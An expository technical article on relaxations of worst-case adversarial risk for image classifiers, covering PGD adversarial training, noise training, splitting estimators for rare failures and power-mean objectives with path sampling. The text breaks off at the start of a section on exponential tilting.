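# Relaxations of worst-case robust risk in adversarial learning

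## Worst-case robust risk and what can be weakened in it

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for example "cat" to a photograph. Its worst-case robust risk measures how badly it performs when an adversary may alter every input within fixed limits. A relaxation of that risk is a weaker measure that excludes some of the alterations, penalizes the adversary for making them, or is less strict in some other way. Researchers have proposed many relaxations, mostly because training a neural network against the full worst case takes a lot of computation and tends to make the network perform worse on unaltered inputs.

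Researchers study worst-case risk because of adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the network gets them wrong. Networks trained in the usual way are very vulnerable to these. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.38% of the test images correctly, but only 1.25% when an attack could shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 (eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255).

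Some notation. Let $h$ be the classifier and let $(x, y)$ be an input with its correct label, drawn from some data distribution. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ scores the answer. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss instead, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, because it has slopes for an optimiser to follow. The standard risk is the expected loss on unperturbed inputs:

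$$\mathrm{SR}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big]$$

Under the 0-1 loss this is the plain error rate, and one minus it is the clean accuracy.

Now add a perturbation set $\Delta$, the changes to an input that count as allowed, such as every change of at most 8/255 per pixel. Worst-case robust risk, also called adversarial risk, replaces the loss at $x$ with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation causes:

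$$\mathrm{AR}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(h(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Under the 0-1 loss it becomes

$$\mathrm{AR}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, \delta \in \Delta : h(x+\delta) \neq y\big]\Big]$$

so an input counts as a failure if even one allowed perturbation produces an error, however rare that perturbation is. (Leaving the input alone is normally one of the allowed perturbations, so the worst-case risk is never below the standard risk.) The expectation runs over the data only. Nothing in the formula specifies how likely any particular perturbation is. Most relaxations do need that extra ingredient, a probability distribution over the perturbation set, and for many of them the choice is simply uniform.

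### Adversarial training

The standard way to lower this risk is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting inputs.

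For the attack they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in the allowed region around the image, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the allowed region if it has strayed outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

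Here $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set and $\alpha$ is the step size. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2 with a perturbation limit of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each parameter update therefore required seven more gradient computations than in ordinary training.

The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained normally, and it kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Training against a single-step attack would have taken much less computation, but when Mądry and colleagues tried it at this perturbation size, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that the attack produced and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting the same class for every input, even when normal training of the same network worked.

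### Three complaints

**Lost clean accuracy.** This complaint rests on one theorem and many measurements, which are easy to confuse with each other. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves the theorem for a distribution with two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. A large number $d$ of weak features each follow a normal distribution whose mean is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$, of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average identifies the label more than 99% of the time.

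Suppose the adversary may shift every feature by $2\eta$, which is far too little to flip the strong feature but exactly enough to make all the weak features lean towards the wrong label. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1. Without an adversary, such an input almost always has the label −1 and a wrong strong feature, so a classifier with near-perfect clean accuracy must predict −1. The adversary can make typical +1 inputs look like this. By the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate) has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% caps robust accuracy at 19%, and 96% caps it at 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data doesn't help, since the conflict between clean and robust accuracy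 is in the distribution itself.

That proves a trade-off for one constructed distribution. For photographs, the trade-off has only been observed, though very consistently. In the experiments by Robey and colleagues, PGD training reduced the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 94.38% to 84.38%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, between 186 robust models from a public leaderboard and ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures. More than half of these matches were only closely related architectures, but the gap was similar for the 41 exact matches, at 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 for the ten exact matches. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection reached 93.6% clean accuracy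 and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of strong attacks. The loss of clean accuracy has therefore shrunk considerably since 2017, but it remains.

Clean and robust accuracy also conflict among robust methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compared over twenty lower-compute variants of adversarial training, and the ones with the best clean accuracy had some of the worst robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one of them scored 66.79% on clean data and 18.83% under AutoAttack.

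Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the loss is not inevitable for images. They found that the closest two images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differ by 0.212 at their most different pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. They also proved that if every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate under every perturbation of size up to $r$.

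Yang and colleagues' result is only an existence proof. The classifier needs the distance to every possible member of each class, and a training set supplies only a sample. After finding large gaps between training and test accuracy in robust networks, they blamed current training methods for the trade-off. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the two classes overlap in the distribution constructed for that theorem but, as far as anyone has measured, not in the image sets.

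**The need for data.** The existence of a robust classifier doesn't mean that a learner can find it from a reasonable number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with a theorem called "No Free Robustness". *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) recounts an earlier theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, whatever $d$ is, but robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. The 2019 paper also proves that for some very simple classes of classifiers, no amount of data is enough for robust learning if the learner must return a member of the class. None of these theorems shows that photographs are such a case. In practice, robust accuracy carries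 over from training data to test data less well than clean accuracy does, which is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them.

For a neural network, the inner maximisation is non-concave. The loss has many separate peaks as the perturbation varies, and reaching one doesn't show whether a higher one exists elsewhere. The evidence that PGD works despite this is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They granted that there could be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods don't find.

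The outer step also uses an approximation: it treats the gradient of the loss at the perturbation the attack found as the gradient of the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is continuously differentiable and the maximiser is exact. Some common network components are not continuously differentiable, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the training loss still decreases in practice.

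Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against one run of 40 PGD steps, but the same network scored 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

### What can be weakened

Worst-case robust risk has several parts, and researchers have loosened each of them.

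- The maximum over perturbations. An average, a quantile or an average over the worst few percent can take its place. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, describe this as facing a "lazy adversary", who draws a perturbation at random where the usual adversary searches for the worst one. The hope is that a few rare perturbations cause most of the trouble. Robey and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that adversarial examples occupy regions of very small volume.
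- The hard distance limit. A perturbation of 8/255 costs the adversary nothing, and one of 9/255 is forbidden. That cliff is hard to defend as a description of anything real. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and also that people fail on much of what this model gets wrong. Some of the "allowed" images, in other words, no longer show anything recognisable. An alternative is to let the adversary go any distance and charge for it.
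- The step-shaped loss. Call the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation of an input causes an error its failure share. The worst-case 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the failure share rises above zero. A ramp or some other smooth curve can replace the step.
- The competitor. Learning theory judges a learner by comparison with the best classifier in some class. The comparison gets easier if that best classifier has to meet a stricter standard than the learner does, for instance a slightly larger perturbation set.

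Raman and colleagues divide the existing proposals into those that relax the loss and those that relax the competitor. This distinction is useful because relaxing the loss changes what counts as success for a trained classifier, whereas relaxing the competitor can leave that criterion unchanged and affect only how good a result the theory guarantees.

Robey and colleagues set three tests for any proposal between the average case and the worst case. It should interpolate between clean and adversarial performance, have an interpretable parameter that controls the balance, and be tractable, with a training algorithm that needs only a reasonable amount of computation. These tests are sensible, but Robey and colleagues also propose a method of their own, which they judge to pass all three, while they judge two earlier proposals to pass only the first. The interpolation test also has a minor problem.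 An objective that weights perturbations by probability gives no weight to failures of probability zero, so at its strictest setting it reaches the essential supremum (the maximum with such failures ignored), which is not always the true maximum. A more important problem is that none of the tests measures how well the trained classifier resists an attacker who searches for perturbations that cause errors.

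### What the word "relaxation" does not cover here

The word has a second, nearly opposite meaning in the same field. Certification is the business of proving that no allowed perturbation changes a classifier's answer. The exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so one common approach replaces the problem with a convex one that includes every outcome the real network can produce, and some that it can't. The maximum over this larger set is computable and can only be higher. Mathematicians call this a convex relaxation, because it relaxes the *constraints* of the maximisation. As a standard for the classifier it is stricter than the worst case. For any one input the order is

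$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{certified bound}$$

The relaxations discussed here are at or below the worst-case risk. A low value for one of them doesn't prove that the maximum is low, whereas a low certified upper bound does. The loss found by a PGD attack also can't exceed the worst case, but that is because PGD searches for the maximum and may not find it.

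Two popular training methods, TRADES and MART, address the same complaints but also don't belong on the list, because both still look for the worst perturbation in the set and change the loss instead. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), TRADES adds a regularising term that balances clean accuracy against robustness near the decision boundary, and MART gives different weight to examples that the network misclassifies.

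### A running example

A small invented case makes the differences between objectives easy to see. Take one input with 1,000 possible perturbations, all equally likely.

| Number of perturbations | Loss | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 985 | 0.1 | right |
| 14 | 2 | wrong |
| 1 | 8 | wrong |

If the loss is cross-entropy, these values correspond to giving the correct label a probability of about 90%, 14% and 0.03%.

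The maximum loss is 8 and comes from a single perturbation, so it would still be 8 if the classifier handled the other 999 perfectly. Under the worst-case 0-1 loss, the input counts as a failure. An attack that got stuck on one of the 14 perturbations with a loss of 2 would return 2, and training would use that as the maximum.

The mean is

$$\frac{985 \times 0.1 + 14 \times 2 + 1 \times 8}{1000} = \frac{134.5}{1000} = 0.1345$$

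which is barely above the loss of a typical perturbation.

The failure share is 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%. It gives the perturbation with loss 8 the same weight as each of those with loss 2, because it counts errors regardless of their loss.

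## Averaging over random perturbations

The weakest relaxation replaces the maximum over perturbations with an average under a perturbation distribution $r$. The result is the perturbation-averaged risk:

$$\mathrm{PA}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta), y)\big]\Big]$$

Under the 0-1 loss, the inner expectation is an input's failure share, so the perturbation-averaged risk is the mean failure share over the data. If $r$ puts all its weight on the zero perturbation, this risk reduces to the standard risk.

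### Training with noise

Drawing an input and adding a random perturbation is equivalent to drawing from a noisier data distribution. The perturbation-averaged risk is therefore the standard risk on noisy data, and ordinary training works unchanged. Each training step adds a fresh random perturbation to a training image, computes the gradient of the loss on the result, and updates the network. Because there is no inner maximisation, an update takes about as much computation as it would without the noise.

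Averaging over random perturbations predates concern about adversarial examples. Robey and colleagues trace it to a 1992 paper by Holmström and Koistinen. In a related paper, *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, Koistinen and Holmström (1991) used noise to stop small networks from overfitting. They tested it on a problem with two overlapping classes in four dimensions, where the best possible classifier has an error rate of 11.6%. Noise cut the average error rate from 28.1% to 18.9% with 44 training examples, and from 21.0% to 14.5% with 176. They warned that the noise level needs to be chosen carefully, and set it by cross-validation, which scores each candidate level on examples left out of the fit.

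Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does when it is small. Let $y_k$ be the network's outputs, and let the noise have mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in each input coordinate, independently. Expanding the squared error in powers of the noise makes the first-order term average to zero. One of the second-order terms contains second derivatives of the network, but it vanishes (to this order) at the minimum, because there the network's output at each input equals the average target. What remains is a penalty on the slopes:

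$$\text{error with noise} \;\approx\; \text{error without noise} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{k,i}\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The two sides are equivalent in the sense that the same network minimises both. Bishop derived a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss.

Noise training flattens the network's response to its input, but a network that barely responds to random noise can still be highly vulnerable to an attacker when the input has many dimensions. If an output is roughly linear near some input, with gradient $g$, random noise typically changes that output by about $\eta\,\|g\|$. A perturbation of the same length that points along $g$ changes it by $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the aligned perturbation has about 55 times the effect.

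### Corruption without an adversary

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021) argued in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that the perturbation-averaged risk, which they call the "statistically robust risk", deserves to be an objective in its own right. Their main reason is that many real perturbations don't come from an adversary. For example, the errors caused by a self-driving car's imperfect sensors or by differences between hospitals' scanners don't depend on where the classifier is weak.

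Their medical example compares two networks. The first resists every allowed perturbation on 80% of the scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. The second resists 95% of random perturbations overall but is fully robust on far fewer scans. The first network has the lower worst-case risk. Patients would still be better off with the second if more than a quarter of random perturbations to the remaining 20% of scans fool the first, because the first's overall failure rate would then exceed 5% (a quarter of 20%), which is the second's rate.

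Wang and colleagues also argue that this risk carries over better from training data to test data. The usual theory bounds the gap using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. For a loss between 0 and $c$ whose slope in the network's output is at most $\gamma$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\beta$, every network in the class satisfies

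$$\mathrm{PA}(h) - \widehat{\mathrm{PA}}(h) \;\le\; 2c\gamma R + 3c\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{PA}}$ is the same risk estimated on $N$ training inputs with sampled noise, and $R$ is the complexity of the networks on those noisy inputs. The bound is essentially the one for ordinary learning. Known upper bounds on $R$ depend on dimension only through the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Yin and colleagues showing that the corresponding complexity for worst-case risk grows at least as fast as the square root of the input dimension.

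The comparison suggests that the worst-case gap is larger but doesn't prove it. Complexity appears in an upper bound on the gap, so high complexity allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their measurements are better evidence that the worst-case gap is larger.

They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 in four ways: normally, with uniform noise of up to about 8/255 per pixel, with uniform noise of up to about 25/255, and with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

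| Tested on | Ordinary training | Noise, 8/255 | Noise, 25/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Random noise, 25/255 | 57.6 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| PGD attack, 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 40.1 |

The gaps between training and test accuracy fit the theory. The PGD-trained network scored 67.3% on its training images under attack, 27.2 points more than on the test images. No network had a gap of more than 8.8 points on clean or noisy images.

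Noise training gave almost no protection against PGD (bottom row), which fits the calculation about dimensions. PGD training, however, gave considerable protection against noise. The PGD-trained network trailed the best noise-trained network by about four points on noisy images, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that worst-case training is suboptimal for random corruption. But it scored the same with and without noise of 8/255, so the gap there comes from lower clean accuracy rather than sensitivity to noise. Noise of that size is also a mild test, since it lowered even the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3.5 points. The PGD-trained network also took about six times as long to train.

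These early results come from one architecture and one fairly weak attack. Later benchmarks have measured noise training on many more models. An experiment on MNIST with a much smaller network showed the same trade-off, in which heavier training noise helped against heavier test noise but reduced clean accuracy.

One perturbation per image was enough for these results. A single draw gives a very poor estimate of how often perturbations cause failure on one image, but the errors cancel over a large data set. A few fragile images also contribute most of the risk, so poor estimates for the robust ones hardly matter. According to an appendix to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, training with five perturbations per image performed about as well as training with one.

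The appendix also breaks the CIFAR-10 averages down by image. Both the network trained on 8/255 noise and the PGD-trained network classified more than 80% of the images correctly under nearly all random perturbations. The PGD-trained network misclassified most of its remaining images under nearly all perturbations, whereas the noise-trained network misclassified many of its remaining images under only some of them. This partial robustness gave the noise-trained network its better average.

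### Measuring very small failure shares

For a single input, the cancelling of errors is no help, and a failure share of one in a billion is hard to tell from zero. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had proposed the failure share as a measure for networks that someone has already trained. Formal verification answers only whether any failure exists. Their measure also shows how common failures are. (They counted a failure when the perturbation changed the network's own answer, so a network that always gives the same wrong answer would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues switched to the true label for that reason.)

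The simplest way to estimate the failure probability is to draw many random perturbations and compute the fraction that fail. If three perturbations in a billion fail, this method needs over 300 million draws on average to find one failure, and about 33 billion to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true failure probability.

Webb and colleagues instead adapted multi-level splitting, a method that *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces to Kahn and Harris in 1951. It needs a score $s$ that shows how close a perturbation comes to causing a failure. For a classifier, $s$ is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original answer, so a failure means $s \ge 0$. The method then sets rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$, and splits one tiny probability into a product of moderate ones:

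$$\mathbb{P}(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{P}\big(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, it runs like this:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the perturbation distribution and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the level at the value that the top tenth reach, and record a factor of 0.1. If that value is already above zero, set the level at zero, record the share of perturbations that reach it, and stop.
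3. Discard the perturbations below the level and copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps. For uniform noise, accept a step if it stays inside the perturbation set and above the level, and otherwise stay put. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new perturbations, and multiply the recorded factors at the end.

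For a failure probability of three in a billion, the first eight factors are about 0.1 each and the last is about 0.3. If the copies spread out well, the eight rounds of moves take about 80 million network evaluations, while plain sampling needs 33 billion for similar precision. If no failures exist, the levels would keep rising forever, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running product falls below a chosen threshold.

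They checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal verification had already settled, 172 of which had violations. Splitting classified all 500 correctly in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes and ten billion draws per property and missed eight of the rarest violations. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where formal verification was infeasible, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

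Each failure the method finds is real, but an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence. The random steps also explore high-dimensional inputs slowly, and CIFAR-10 needed more of them than MNIST for the same accuracy. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) used splitting to test whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with finite-sample guarantees. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) added the network's gradients, which Webb and colleagues had suggested as a way to speed up the method. *SCARCE* (2026) still uses the levels, the quantile rule and the random steps unchanged.

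### What the average hides

The average loss can be low even when the classifier fails throughout a small region of the perturbation set. In the running example, the mean loss is 0.1345, although 15 of the 1,000 perturbations produce a wrong answer. A classifier with a loss of 0.1345 on every perturbation would have the same mean and no failures.

Training on the mean can also favor improving perturbations that the classifier already gets right over fixing its failures. Halving the loss on the 985 perturbations it gets right would lower the mean by 0.049, while fixing all 15 failures, by bringing each loss down to 0.1, would lower it by only 0.035. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same kind of limitation, because against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

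Whether this is a defect depends on where the perturbations come from. If they are random and $r$ describes them, the perturbation-averaged risk under the 0-1 loss is the error rate that users will experience. Someone whose scanner adds noise of this kind faces a 1.5% chance of a wrong answer on the example input, and training that misclassified the 985 to get the 15 right would make that person worse off. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the loss should reflect that. Wang and colleagues did this on MNIST by weighting errors on the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily. Ordinary training overfitted badly, while the noise-trained network had a lower test loss on noisy images than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

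The reply holds only if the corruption is random and drawn once. If 1.5% of random perturbations cause an error, someone who can keep retrying with fresh noise has an even chance of getting a wrong answer within 46 attempts, without knowing anything about the network. Randomized smoothing uses random noise to get guarantees against an adversary, but it does so by building a new classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input.

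### Choosing the distribution

The choice of $r$ matters because even a uniform distribution can give almost no weight to some kinds of perturbation. Suppose each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image receives independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 in either direction. The perturbation set includes brightening the whole image by 8/255, but independent changes to 3,072 values almost cancel, so the average brightness typically changes by less than a tenth of 1/255. A classifier could therefore fail on every image brightened by 8/255, and its perturbation-averaged risk would hardly change.

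Wang and colleagues consider it usually infeasible to model deployment noise exactly. They advise giving some probability to every kind of perturbation that matters, such as rotations if the images may arrive rotated, and training with more variance than one expects to meet. Their MNIST results offer some support, since a network trained on heavy-tailed Cauchy noise did reasonably well on uniform noise. But both are kinds of independent pixel noise, so the result gives little evidence about robustness to a brightness change or rotation that the training distribution leaves out.

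## Power means and exponential tilting between the average and the maximum

The perturbation-averaged risk weights each perturbation only by how likely it is. Two other objectives also average over a perturbation distribution $r$ but give extra weight to perturbations with a high loss. Each has a parameter that moves it from the plain average towards the maximum.

### Raising the loss to a power

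Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the loss to a power $q \ge 1$, average it over perturbations, and take the $q$-th root:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta), y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the $L^q$ norm of the loss, or power mean. It is the ordinary average at $q = 1$. As $q$ grows, the largest losses make up a larger share of the total, and as $q \to \infty$ the norm approaches the essential supremum, which is the maximum ignoring failures of probability zero. The essential supremum equals the true maximum if the loss varies smoothly with the perturbation and $r$ covers the whole perturbation set. Even without those conditions, the difference may not matter much. Robey and colleagues cite a result by Bungert and colleagues that, for rich enough classes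 of classifiers, the lowest achievable risk can be the same whether it is defined with the essential supremum or the true maximum.

In the running example, the norm for $q = 2$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{985 \times 0.01 + 14 \times 4 + 1 \times 64}{1000}} = \sqrt{0.12985} \approx 0.36$$

compared with an average of 0.1345. For $q = 10$, the single worst perturbation supplies almost the whole sum, and the norm is about $8 \times (1/1000)^{1/10} \approx 4.0$. The same shortcut gives 7.5 for $q = 100$.

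Rice and colleagues think people usually want something between the average and the maximum, and their best argument for this uses Gaussian noise as an example. A Gaussian has no outer limit, so the "worst" perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the original image, and robustness to it is meaningless. The average over Gaussian noise is well defined but a weak test, because random draws are rarely good adversarial examples. An intermediate $q$ gives more weight to unusually harmful draws than the average does, without giving much weight to extremely improbable ones.

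### Estimating the norm

The simplest way to estimate the $L^q$ norm is to draw $m$ random perturbations, average $\ell^q$ over them and take the $q$-th root. This works for $q = 1$ but not for large $q$, because a sample is likely to miss the few perturbations that determine the norm. In the running example, the true $L^{10}$ norm is 4.0, but about 90% of samples of 100 perturbations miss the one with loss 8. Most of these samples give an estimate of around 1.3, and those with no failures give 0.1. Samples that include the worst perturbation give about 5.

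Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead, a technique that originated in physics. Define a family of distributions that prefer high-loss perturbations more strongly as $t$ increases:

$$p_t(\delta) = \frac{\ell(\delta)^t\, r(\delta)}{z(t)}, \qquad z(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\ell(\delta)^t\big]$$

Here $\ell(\delta)$ is short for the loss at $x + \delta$. The goal is $z(q)^{1/q}$. Differentiating $\log z(t)$ gives the average log-loss under $p_t$:

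$$\frac{d}{dt}\log z(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\ell(\delta)^t \log \ell(\delta)\big]}{z(t)} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_t}\big[\log \ell(\delta)\big]$$

Since $z(0) = 1$, integrating from 0 to $q$ and dividing by $q$ gives the logarithm of the norm:

$$\log z(q)^{1/q} = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_t}\big[\log \ell(\delta)\big]\, dt$$

So it is enough to draw one perturbation at each of $m$ evenly spaced values of $t$ between 0 and $q$ and take the geometric mean of their losses. In the running example, almost all draws at $t = 0$ have loss 0.1. At $t = 2$, the chances of drawing a loss of 0.1, 2 or 8 are about 8%, 43% and 49%, and by $t = 10$ almost every draw has loss 8.

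That leaves the problem of drawing from $p_t$. Instead of the random steps that Webb and colleagues used for splitting, Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the loss. It treats the perturbation as the position of a moving particle:

1. Give each pixel a random momentum.
2. Simulate the motion for $L$ short steps. The gradient of $t \log \ell$ pushes the momentum towards higher loss, and the momentum moves the perturbation.
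3. If a pixel crosses the edge of the perturbation set, reflect it back inside and reverse its momentum, like a ball bouncing off a wall.
4. Accept the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation, and otherwise stay put.
5. Raise $t$ and continue from the current position.

At large $t$ this resembles a PGD attack with added noise. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) reports preliminary theory showing that even simple versions of the method behave well for a considerably larger class of distributions than random-walk sampling does.

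### Measurements at intermediate q

The table gives the path-sampling estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). The last column is the average loss that PGD found with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1{,}000$ | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
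| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The noise-trained network is the best of the three at $q = 1$ and $q = 10$, but at $q = 100$ its loss is twice that of the PGD-trained network. On MNIST, the same reversal comes earlier, between $q = 1$ and $q = 10$. Measuring only the two extremes would show that the ranking changes, but not at what value of $q$.

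With the same number of iterations, plain sampling estimated 1.153 at $q = 100$ and 1.216 at $q = 1{,}000$ for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, less than half and about a quarter of the path-sampling values. Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as more accurate, which is reasonable because taking a root makes the plain estimate too low on average. But path sampling also has errors. On the PGD-trained MNIST network at $q = 10$, it gave 0.048 while plain sampling gave 0.051, so path sampling was probably less accurate there.

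Even at $q = 1{,}000$, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's loss is only about 28% of the loss PGD found. Some of the gap may be estimation error, but a large gap would remain with a perfect estimator. Suppose the loss is at its maximum $M$ whenever all 3,072 pixel values move in the right direction, and negligible otherwise. Uniform noise moves them all in the right direction with probability $2^{-3072}$, so the norm at $q = 1{,}000$ is $M \times 2^{-3.072}$, or about $0.12M$. In the running example, where the worst perturbation has a probability of one in a thousand, $q = 10$ gives about half the maximum. A given $q$ is therefore much less strict when the worst perturbations are rarer, and in high dimensions they can be extremely rare.

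An experiment with a much smaller perturbation set fits this explanation. Rice and colleagues allowed flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling by up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels, so a few numbers describe each perturbation. Because these transformations aren't differentiable in their setup, the researchers replaced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with random steps. For an ordinary network, the estimate at $q = 1{,}000$ was 4.889, about 87% of the estimated worst-case loss of 5.625. But their worst-case estimate was the highest loss the random steps encountered, which is a weaker test than a dedicated attack.

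### Training on the norm

Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on the $L^q$ objective. One set used 50 random perturbations per image, and the other used path sampling with 25 samples of two steps each, so both used 50 iterations. At $q = 1{,}000$, path sampling was clearly better. Its network had an $L^{1000}$ loss of 0.684 and a loss of 1.646 under PGD, compared with 1.268 and 3.488 for the network trained with random perturbations. At $q = 10$, random perturbations did better on most measures, including the $L^{10}$ loss (0.058 against 0.075).

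The network trained against 50-step PGD did much better than either on the strict measurements, with an $L^{1000}$ loss of 0.187 and a PGD loss of 0.270. So at $q = 1{,}000$, training for the worst case gave a lower loss than training on the $q = 1{,}000$ objective itself. Path sampling did better on the milder measurements. Its $q = 1{,}000$ network had a loss of 0.024 on random noise, compared with 0.039 for the PGD-trained network.

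On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that accumulating enough samples for a reasonable estimate made training difficult. With $m$ samples of $L$ steps each, one update needs roughly $mL$ gradient computations through the network, and the step size and momentum variance also need careful tuning. Robey and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues when they criticise the norm for requiring too much computation during training, and Rice and colleagues themselves call the best way to estimate it in training an open question. The criticism is right, at least for the estimator Rice and colleagues proposed, because seven or ten steps of PGD take much less computation than that estimator's 50 iterations, even though PGD aims at the maximum, which is a harder target.

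### Exponential tilting

The other objective replaces the power with an exponential. For $t > 0$, the tilted loss of one input is

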